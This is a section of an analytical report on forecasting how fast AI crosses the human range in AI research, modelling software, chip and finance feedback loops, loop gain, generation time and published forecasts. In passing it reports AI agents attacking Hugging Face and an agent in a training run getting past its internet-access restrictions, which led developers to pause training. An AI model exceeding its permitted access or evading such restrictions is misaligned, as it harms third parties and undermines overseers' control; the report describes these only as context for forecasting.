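In the report, "intelligence explosion" means very fast AI progress driven by AI improving AI. It could take three forms. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop, in which AI improves AI software. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion also needs AI to expand chip production. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 75% chance that software and chip technology together produce accelerating progress, and about 90% for all three loops. They think the software loop could plausibly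 fade after about 3 orders of magnitude, with faster growth returning only later, through chips and factories.

Only the fastest parts of the chip technology loop could matter during a crossing of one to two years. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks. Improvements to chipmaking machines take longer, because suppliers have to build the machines and factories have to install them. Research on materials can take longer still.

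Even a finished chip design takes time to have much effect. Suppose every new chip is 30% faster from the first day of the crossing, and the world's stock of AI computing power would otherwise grow 2.5x a year. Without the speedup, chips added since that day would provide 37% of the total after six months and 60% after a year, so making them 30% faster raises the total by 11% and then 18%. A developer could get the full 30% by using only new chips for its largest run, which would be worth about a month of progress.

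Output can rise quickly when a better chip design is ready. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful TPU models. Newer chips can also run more AI agents for the same raw computing power, because that work depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6x. The extra growth in agent capacity helps the crossing mainly by adding AI researchers, so it belongs in the effort multiplier and not in c.

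AI would also have to be good at designing chips, which is a different skill from AI research. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip work later than software, because the tasks are more varied and experiments need physical equipment. Much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice outside AI companies, so developers have less data to train on. An AI halfway up the human range in AI research may therefore be much less useful to a chip designer than to an AI researcher.

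New factories take years to build, so the chip production loop cannot affect a crossing this short. The loop could matter if the range were 4 orders of magnitude wide and algorithmic progress slowed.

### Adding faster compute growth to the running example

In the next table, the growth rate of training compute changes partway through the crossing. Everything else is as before, including the 3x yearly growth of staff and experiment compute, so the crossing takes 18.5 months if the growth rate of training compute doesn't change. All times are illustrative.

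| New growth of training compute | From the start | From month 6 | From month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 23.4 months | 21.7 months | 20.1 months |
| 6x a year | 16.8 months | 17.4 months | 18.0 months |
| 10x a year | 14.5 months | 15.9 months | 17.2 months |

A rise in compute growth to 6x seems plausible from about month 6 if a developer moves compute out of experiments, and from about month 12 if it has to wait for new chips. This would shorten the crossing by about a month in the first case and two weeks in the second. Even a rise to 10x from month 12 would save less than six weeks. The effect would be large only if growth were that fast from the start, which would require someone to have already ordered the chips.

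Faster compute growth would matter more if the human range is wide, because the extra compute would have longer to accumulate. If the range is 2 orders of magnitude, forecasters can leave out the faster growth without much error.

### What could slow compute growth

Slower compute growth has a bigger effect in the table, partly because it can start immediately. If training compute grew only 2.5x a year from the first month, as chip sales do, the crossing would take 23.4 months instead of the constant-rate estimate of 21. A general shortage of chips would also slow experiments. If experiment compute also grew 2.5x a year instead of 3x, the crossing would take about 24 months.

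Power is one possible cause. In January 2026 Epoch AI counted AI chips with the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. They needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. Chips also need memory, and a shortage of memory or power would limit how many chips a developer could use, however many TSMC made.

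Local opposition has stopped some data centres. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites The Economist's count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in the past three years. That is small next to the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026. Cancellations have probably reduced compute by less than the $85 billion total suggests, since a company can often build elsewhere, but each move takes time.

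Finance may become a tighter limit. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings. If investment by the four largest spenders kept growing 77% a year, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2028, about 7% of current annual US GDP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that developers could "run out of GDP" if the economy grows too slowly to support the spending.

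Developers can also pause training voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It planned to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

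The September pause stopped training runs and also banned tool use, which takes away much of the help that AI agents give researchers. Suppose such a pause came halfway through the crossing and lasted three months. If people kept improving the algorithms and new chips kept arriving, the next training run could use both. The developer would lose only the AI help, or about half a month of progress. If research stopped as well, the crossing would take the full three months longer. Pauses can also weaken the finance loop, because an unreleased model brings in no revenue to buy more chips. For example, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

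### Loops that are too weak alone

Feedback loops through chips and finance may matter more after AI crosses the human range, because several weak loops can reinforce one another. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one research sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the combined feedback is stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

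A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that making AI software 10% better speeds up software research by 7%. Software's growth rate then falls, because the software has improved by more than the research has sped up. Suppose the same is true of chips. Now suppose that a 10% improvement in either sector also speeds up research in the other by 4%. When both sectors are 10% better, research in each runs 11% faster, so the growth rate rises in both.

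In the working paper's simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which is roughly where the crossing ends, so the six-year figure is better evidence of what might follow the crossing than of how long the crossing takes.

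*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* builds on this model and adds up the strengths of three kinds of feedback. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1.

- The core loop runs from better algorithms to better AI to faster research.
- An indirect economic loop runs from better AI to higher output, which pays for more training compute and data, which make AI better still.
- A direct economic loop uses the extra output to buy compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up work on algorithms.

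Both economic loops depend on how much output rises when AI improves. AI's effect on the output of the whole economy is still weak. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The effect on a single AI company's revenue is much stronger, and the paper describes the loop through that revenue as obviously already running.

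The paper does not estimate the economic loops, but its figures allow a rough calculation for one company. Each year, revenue grows about 3x and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 15 points, so each point goes with 7.6% more revenue. Since the index rises 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, 10% more training compute would bring in nearly 5% more revenue. The indirect loop therefore has a strength of about 0.5. The paper's figures for the core loop give a strength of about 0.6, or 0.3 after allowing for the limited role of labour in research. The combined strength is between 0.8 and 1.1, so it could be above or below the critical value, even though each loop alone is well below it.

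This calculation attributes all revenue growth to better AI and assumes that compute purchases keep pace with revenue, which a chip shortage could prevent. It also leaves out the direct loop and the value of extra data, which would raise the total. Even a total above 1 would have little effect during a short crossing, because if turning money into a better model takes about a year, the finance loop completes only one or two rounds before AI reaches the level of the best researchers.

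## Telling a faster crossing from a hyperbolic one

AI that helps to build better AI can raise the growth rate of effective compute during the crossing. What happens to the growth rate after that depends on the strength of the feedback, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **A higher rate that settles.** Growth speeds up and then levels off. It stays at the new level only while developers keep adding staff and chips.
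- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** The growth rate keeps rising even if human labour and compute stop growing.
- **Hyperbolic growth.** The growth rate rises so fast that the curve would reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

The constant-rate estimate can be too slow in all three cases, so a crossing faster than the estimate is weak evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining, and even weaker evidence that it is hyperbolic.

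### The critical loop gain

In the Jones equation, algorithmic efficiency grows faster with more research effort and more slowly as ideas get harder to find. To find out whether AI help alone can sustain growth, suppose staff, experiment compute and training compute stay fixed, so effective compute grows only through better algorithms.

In the running example, the effort multiplier rises from 1 to 5 over two orders of magnitude, so each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies effort by the square root of 5, or 2.24. With both exponents at 0.5, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.5, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 3.2. AI help therefore slows the decline in growth but doesn't stop it, and the growth rate falls to 47% of its previous value each time algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold.

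When the returns to research (r) are 1, growth holds steady only if each tenfold rise in effective compute also raises effort tenfold. If effort rises by more than that, the growth rate climbs without any outside help. The loop gain (G) expresses this as one number:

G = r × log10(M) / W

Here M is the effort multiplier at the top of the human range and W is the width of that range. Feedback sustains itself if the loop gain G is above 1, which requires M to exceed 10^(W/r). In the running example this threshold is 100, and a multiplier of 5 gives a loop gain of only 0.35.

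The threshold depends heavily on r and the width of the range. For a range of 2 orders of magnitude, it is 10 if r is 2 and 10,000 if r is 0.5. If the range is only half an order of magnitude wide and r is 1, the threshold is 3.2, so a multiplier of 5 would be enough. But AI might cross a range that narrow before any better model could help.

With the exponents used earlier (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute), a hundredfold multiplier would require about 4,300 times as much research labour if experiment compute is fixed. Better tools for human researchers could not plausibly provide that, so most of the labour would have to come from very large numbers of AI researchers.

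*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives the same threshold from a more general model. Its recursive reproduction number is the gain in research productivity that an improvement brings back to the developer, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the Jones equation, this number equals G. An extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and its effect shrinks from cycle to cycle if the number is below 1.

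In Burtsev's model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. A company can therefore progress very quickly when feedback is weak, and progress under strong feedback can at first be too slow to notice. Feedback can also weaken later if a research approach has a limit, because progress gets harder without bound near that limit. The reproduction number then falls back below 1 unless someone finds a new approach.

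Companies also learn from one another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of two companies has a loop gain of 0.6 from its own improvements and another 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a gain of 1.1.

### How each path looks in the running example

The next table uses the running example with harder ideas. Staff and experiment compute keep growing 3x a year, training compute grows 4.5x, r is 1, and the effort multiplier rises geometrically. The last column assumes the multiplier keeps rising at the same pace after AI passes the best researchers. All figures are illustrative.

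| Effort multiplier at the top (M) | Loop gain (G) | Crossing time | Growth of algorithmic efficiency if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21 months | Stays at 3x a year |
| 5 | 0.35 | 18.5 months | Settles at about 12x a year |
| 10 | 0.5 | 17.4 months | Settles at about 40x a year |
| 100 | 1 | 13.7 months | Keeps rising, but only because outside inputs grow |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 10.6 months | Reaches infinity after 14 months |

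Every multiplier above 1 makes the crossing faster than the constant-rate estimate, including those far below the critical value.

The settling rates come from a short calculation. Growth in algorithmic efficiency can be steady only if it equals r times the growth in effort. Effort grows for two reasons: outside inputs grow at a rate gX, and better AI adds G orders of magnitude of effort for each order of effective compute. Effective compute itself grows at the rate of algorithmic efficiency plus the rate of training compute, gT. When r is 1, solving for the steady rate gives:

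long-run rate = (gX + G × gT) / (1 − G)

With G at 0.35, this is (0.48 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.65, or 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, about 12x. Annual growth takes years to approach that rate, rising from 4.9x after one year to 6.2x at the end of the crossing, 9.5x after three years and 11.5x after five.

Growth that settles can still be fast. As G approaches 1, the formula's denominator approaches zero, and at G = 0.8 the formula gives growth of about 100,000x a year. AI would have crossed the range, and something outside the formula would have changed, long before growth got near that rate. So a forecaster would see much the same crossing with a gain of 0.8 or 1.1.

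Self-sustaining acceleration isn't always fast, either. Suppose M is 1,000, so that G is 1.5, but staff, experiment compute and training compute all stop growing at the start. The growth rate then rises continually and would reach infinity after 3.6 years. But the crossing takes 30 months, longer than the constant-rate estimate of 21 months, because that estimate assumes training compute keeps growing. With G at 0.35 and the same fixed inputs, the crossing would take nearly ten years.

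### Why a simple calculation produces a hyperbola

A multiplier that rises geometrically leads to a singularity whenever the calculation ignores ideas getting harder to find. Suppose AI speeds up all growth in effective compute and the multiplier reaches 5 after two orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude then takes 45% as long as the one before. The first takes 7.3 months, the second 3.3 and the third 1.5, and the infinite series adds up to 13.2 months.

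The calculation gives a date for infinity however weak the AI help is. If the multiplier reached only 1.1 at the top of the range, that date would be 19 years away. The calculation leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, which is the same as setting β to zero in the Jones equation. This makes r infinite, so any AI help puts G above 1. The calculation can still estimate the crossing time, which depends only on the first two orders of magnitude, but the singularity beyond them comes from leaving out β.

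Real data can follow a hyperbola for a long time before departing from it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 to one to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

### Whether current feedback is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contains the most direct attempt to compare today's feedback with the critical value. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

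- The returns to research (r), which the paper sets at 1.
- The rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the quantity with almost no evidence behind it.
- The rise in the index when algorithmic efficiency improves, which the paper puts at 6.5 points for each factor of e, the same as for training compute.

Since the known quantities multiply to 6.5, the unknown one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

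This is the same test as the one for the human range, in different units. A tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index, and effort that grows by 1/6.5 per point, compounded continuously, also rises tenfold over those 15 points.

The paper's estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point, which comes from spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. In terms of the human range, effort would rise 3.7-fold for each tenfold rise in effective compute, which is a loop gain of 0.56.

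The true average is probably lower. Poll respondents probably exaggerated, and AI may already have been some help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, which would leave less of the gain to divide among the 16 points. Converting output to effort with the exponent of 0.55 lowers the loop gain to 0.31. Starting from Kwa's estimate that output rose 2.5-fold lowers it further.

The next table shows these versions. The last column replaces the 3x yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency with Anson Ho's guess of 10x, which raises r from 1 to 2.1. The conversions are illustrative.

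| Assumption about AI help over the 16 points | Effort per tenfold rise in effective compute | Loop gain, r = 1 | Loop gain, r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff poll, output counted as effort (4x) | 3.7x | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Staff poll, converted to effort | 2.0x | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Kwa's output estimate, converted to effort | 1.6x | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Running example (5x across the range) | 2.2x | 0.35 | 0.73 |

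At r = 1, no row comes near the critical value. Reaching it would have required AI help to raise research effort at Anthropic about 12-fold over those 16 points. With experiment compute fixed, that would take an 88-fold rise in researchers' output. At r = 2.1, the least cautious reading of the staff poll exceeds the critical value. The calibration therefore depends as much on the growth of algorithmic efficiency as on how much AI helps researchers.

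An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If productivity had reached only 1.5x after ten points and then risen to 4x over the last six, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last six points would have added 18% each, which is above the threshold. That 18% converts to about 9% in effort, so the example doesn't show that Anthropic has passed the critical value, but it does show that an average below the threshold can't rule this out. According to the paper, the response of research to better AI is probably increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

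In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The condition also describes the feedback at only one moment, so it could later stop holding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an example. If software uses 50% of what a chip can do, AI can at most double its speed, and progress on that part then ends. Acceleration could also be limited to the kind of optimisation that improves algorithms, where a score shows at once whether a change worked. Forecasters who define the human range by optimisation tests could then see AI cross that range quickly while still weak at choosing research directions.

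On the other side, the basic condition leaves out a feedback loop. AI can also make AI cheaper to run, which gives a company more AI researchers on the same chips, and they can look for further savings. The paper shows that this loop could push the combined feedback past the critical value even if the core loop falls short. It describes the loop as weak at present, because agents in METR's NanoGPT test found cheap improvements early and then nearly stopped improving after spending a few thousand dollars.

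### Generation time and Ord's theorem

The Jones equation leaves out the delay before a better model can help researchers build the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, by analogy with the spread of disease, and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Even without a delay in the feedback loop, growth can be faster than exponential and still have no singularity. Ord gives the example of a population of AI researchers in which each member's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the population's size. Growth then speeds up forever, but capability is finite on every date. The equations that economists normally use don't include this case, because in them any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic.

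Faster crossings that aren't hyperbolic become common once the loop takes time. If every generation lasts at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large each improvement is.

Ord's theorem states when a singularity does occur. It requires two things at once:

- The generation times have to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox about fitting endless steps into a limited time.
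- The improvements have to add up without limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

A singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that capability grows without limit, and far exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first hundred generations take 5.2 years and the first ten thousand take 9.8, and the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by a huge factor. If the generation times instead shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, they add up to about 100 years. A singularity then follows even if each generation adds less capability than the one before, as long as the total gain has no upper limit.

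The standard example of shrinking generations goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4 years.

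The example also shows how quickly this becomes unrealistic. The tenth doubling would have to take a day and a half, and the twentieth two minutes. If no generation could take less than three months, the doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. From then on, computers would become 16 times faster each year, which is very fast growth but at a constant rate.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing initially halved every four years, and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. His equations reached infinity after about 5, 11 or 22 years, depending on how much people spent on AI each year. He warned that such infinities usually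 mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected "a growth factor of at least 100" instead.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Changes to the software around a model can take seconds, but they affect a small part of what makes AI good at research. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through phases:

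1. People do the research and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI help shortens the generation time, and the growth rate climbs from human speed towards machine speed.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth continues exponentially at the higher rate.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

During the second phase, a hyperbola could fit the data well even though growth was heading for a higher constant rate. In this account, the time a generation takes limits that rate, while in the running example the limit comes from ideas getting harder to find. Either limit could take effect first.

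### How many generations fit in the crossing

Training a leading model takes about three months, and a developer also has to design, test and deploy it. If the whole loop takes six months, about three generations fit into the 18.5-month crossing. If it takes three months, about six fit, and if it takes a year, only about one and a half do.

Suppose that researchers always work with AI one generation behind the frontier, and that until the first new model arrives they use the one from the bottom of the range. With the effort multiplier rising to 5, the crossing takes 18.5 months without a delay, 19.2 if the generation time is three months, 19.8 if it is six and 20.7 if it is a year. These figures are illustrative, as are those for stronger feedback in the next table.

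| Effort multiplier at the top | Crossing without a delay | Crossing with a six-month generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5 months | 19.8 months |
| 10 | 17.4 months | 19.2 months |
| 100 | 13.7 months | 17.6 months |
| 1,000 | 10.6 months | 16.3 months |

The delay adds little to the crossing time when feedback is weak but a lot when it is strong. Without the delay, a multiplier of 1,000 led to a singularity after 14 months. With it, there is no singularity at month 14, and AI is still more than two months from the top of the range. Raising the multiplier from 5 to 1,000 now shortens the crossing by three and a half months instead of eight. A forecaster who is confident that a generation takes six months can therefore get a usable crossing time without knowing whether feedback is above or below the critical value.

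Li and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their model, AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and r is about 1.39, a value they take from a working paper by Chan and colleagues and use only for illustration. Without a delay, the path is a hyperbola that reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth remains extreme. With a three-month delay, the number of orders of magnitude gained eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof covers models in which all the AI labour arrives late, so it would not apply if some improvements helped research instantly.

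Burtsev finds a matching limit on the speed of the feedback. In each development cycle, a small extra improvement can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback raises that limit, so buying more chips doesn't help.

### What measurements during the crossing can show

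A rising growth rate doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic. Ord considers a measure of AI capability that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability is finite on every date, so the growth isn't hyperbolic, though many readers would think it was. He also points out that whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of growth. A loop gain above 1 today is evidence for a singularity and one below 1 is evidence against, but neither is conclusive, because feedback could strengthen or weaken in later generations.

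The choice of measure can create a singularity, too. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes, so it could shoot up because AI had mastered the kind of task in the test, even if AI was not better than people at everything else.

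Li and colleagues worked out how soon an ideal observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. By their approximate formula, if each improvement raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, the observer needs about 130 of them to keep the chance of error to 5%, and about 60% of the expected time to the singularity is left. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs eight or nine, and only about a tenth of the time is left.

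Eight doublings are a 256-fold gain, more than the 2 orders of magnitude in the running example. If progress comes in large jumps, AI could cross the human range before even this observer knew which path it was on. Real observers have much less information, since they see new models and published papers, often months after the research that produced them.

Uncertainty about the returns to research makes the date even harder to predict. Li and colleagues let r vary with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and it exceeded 1 in about 74% of cases. In those cases, the median time to the singularity without a delay was 17 months, but in 15% of them it was more than five years. When r is just above 1, a singularity is certain in the model but extremely far away.

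The generation time is easier to observe than any of this, because a company knows when it began work on each model and when its researchers started using it. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report these times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

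## Comparing the result with published forecasts

In the running example, AI help shortens the crossing from 21 months to 18.5. In some published forecasts the effect is much bigger, and in others it is very small. None covers exactly the human range in AI research. One covers every cognitive task in the economy, and others start when AI can already do much of the research, so their crossing times aren't directly comparable. But each forecast implies a time with AI help and a time without it, and the ratio between the two shows how much the assumed help shortens the crossing.

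### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson's best guess is that the gap between automating 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) and automating all of them is 4 orders of magnitude wide, but he thought anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He guessed that two more improvements as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cross the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, so this makes the gap about 5 orders of magnitude wide. His estimate from the relation between brain size and IQ was about 2 orders of magnitude.

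Davidson expected effective compute to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers could no longer give their largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. The average of about 0.5 gives the eight years mentioned earlier. His full simulation, which added bottlenecks that the division leaves out, gave about 12 years without AI help and about 5 with it, so feedback shortened the crossing by a factor of 2.4.

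AI speeds up research in the simulation by taking over tasks. If it automates half of them, people can put all their time into the other half, which at least doubles output. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, and Davidson estimated that this could raise the gain to 8x. The gain is between 1.25x and 2x when AI automates a fifth of the tasks, and between 4x and 64x when it automates three quarters.

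The integral gives a rough crossing time. If the automated share rises evenly from 20% to 100% and the gain is always the minimum, the crossing takes 40% as long as it would without AI, a 2.5-fold speedup. The close match with the simulation is partly luck, because the simulation also includes larger gains, which shorten the crossing, and ideas that get harder to find, which lengthen it.

The report's headline figure is a median of 3 years, from 10,000 runs with randomly chosen parameter values. Comparing 3 years with 8 overstates the effect of feedback, because the median gap in those runs was only 3.3 orders of magnitude. The smaller gap shortened the crossing from 5 years to about 4. In some runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, which shortened the crossing by another year.

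The median for software and hardware research tasks alone was 4.3 years, which is the closest of Davidson's figures to the human range in AI research. It is longer than the median for all tasks because AI can do a fifth of research tasks earlier than a fifth of all tasks, when its help is still weak. Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Five years before full automation, software takes 2.4 years to double in the median case. Two years before, it takes 1.2 years, and one year before, it takes 0.2 years.

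Davidson's starting rates are now out of date. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, whereas in the running example it triples every year. At the running example's rate of 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, covering 4 orders takes 3.5 years without AI help, which is less than his 5 years with it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally put AI that can do all cognitive tasks in 2040, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer growth rates.

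Davidson also varied each parameter separately to see which mattered most. The compute needed for full automation came first, because it limits the width of the gap and determines how much more developers can spend. The width of the gap came second. The penalty for adding researchers in parallel (λ in the Jones equation) came third, ahead of the returns to software research. λ also mattered more than the returns in the running example.

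### Objections to Davidson's model

Critics pointed out that Davidson's model gives a result that looks backwards. If a forecaster raises the compute estimate for the hardest tasks, but leaves a fifth of tasks as hard to automate as before, AI automates its first few per cent of tasks sooner.

This happens because the code sets every threshold from two numbers, the compute needed for full automation and the width of the gap. The threshold for automating 5% of tasks is always below the 20% threshold by 36% of the gap's width. Widening the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 7 therefore cuts the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, although the easy tasks themselves haven't changed. In the model, investment takes off when AI can automate 6% of tasks, so the wider gap makes this happen about two and a half years sooner.

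Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched together below it too, as the rule implies. One critic replaced the rule with thresholds that don't move when the gap widens. For a gap of 7 orders of magnitude, the crossing then took 11 years instead of 8.6. Uncertainty about the gap's width would change the result more than that.

The critic also objected to Davidson's claim that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower crossing means full automation arrives earlier. In the model, a wider gap gives weak AI more time to help. But whatever slows the crossing could also make AI less helpful. For example, companies might struggle to fit AI into their existing work. When the critic widened the gap, made the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck and removed the option of replacing some training with longer running time, the crossing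 slowed and full automation came later. The running example has the same weakness because it treats the width of the range and the effort multiplier as independent.

### From the best coder to the best researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the time to cross a gap that starts much later, at the superhuman coder, and ends at an AI that matches the best human researcher. They estimate that people alone would need about 4 years to cross it with training compute fixed. Their median estimate with AI help is 0.3 years.

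At 3x a year, four years of algorithmic progress is 1.9 orders of magnitude, so this gap is about as wide as the human range in the running example, or somewhat narrower if progress without AI would slow down. The crossing times still differ widely, at less than four months and 18.5 months.

The main reason is that Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier is already 5 when the crossing begins, while the running example's rises from 1 to 5. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with the company able to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers on 5% of its compute. If the multiplier in the running example rose geometrically from 5 to 25, with training compute still growing and no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, the crossing would take about 4 months.

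The starting multiplier also matters more than the final one. Lowering the starting multiplier from 5 to 2 raises the 0.4 years calculated earlier to 0.7, while lowering the final one by the same factor, from 25 to 10, raises it only to 0.6.

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the starting multiplier of 5 from guesses about how cheap, fast coding would help:

- Concentrating compute on the most valuable project at any time: 1.5x to 3x.
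- Running smaller experiments: 1.2x to 2x.
- Wasting less compute on bugs and on experiments that should have stopped: 1.2x to 2x.
- Running richer experiments that test more at once: 1.1x to 1.5x.
- Having copies of one AI that share the same blind spots: 0.8x to 1x.

Together these give 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x. Nearly all of the gain comes from using the same chips better, so the estimate depends on AI getting around the compute bottleneck.

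The same method gives 417x for a superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They settled on 25x because two estimates based on surveys of researchers gave 26x and 24x. They accept that the 417x result is a reason to think the 5x estimate is also too high.

Kokotajlo and Lifland account for ideas getting harder to find in their estimates of how long people would need without AI. People would need 4 years to cross the first gap and 19 years to cross the next, which ends at an AI vastly better than the best researcher. The gap after that, to an AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task, would take them 95 years. Over the last two gaps, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 and then to 2,000. If it rises geometrically, the integral gives 0.3 years for the 19-year gap and 0.16 for the 95-year gap, matching the medians in their simulation. Their forecast can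 therefore be checked by hand, and the disagreement is about the inputs. Four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first gap, almost twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* forecasts with a single model. The new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old forecasts did, largely because it predicts a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point. The time AI takes to cross the human range is most sensitive to this early speedup.

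The model starts with AI taking over coding. It then follows AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments, so later progress depends mostly on taste. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

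With Lifland's parameter values, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. The *AI 2027* forecast had a median of about one year for a similar transition. Lifland raises the model's odds to 30% and 60%, partly because it leaves out AI's help with making chips and partly because companies could switch to research that needs less compute. AI passes the best researcher on the way to superintelligence, so the chance of passing the best researcher within a year must be higher than the one-year figures. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for these speeds than for the date of fully automated coding.

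The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published after its April 2026 update, simulates the training run that turns better algorithms into a better AI model. Earlier versions of the forecasting model skipped this step. Including it slows the predicted progress somewhat and makes very fast crossings less likely, as the generation time does in the running example.

The same update corrected an error like the double counting described earlier. The old code set today's rate of progress equal to the rate without AI, so it underestimated how fast effective compute was already growing and predicted progress that was too fast.

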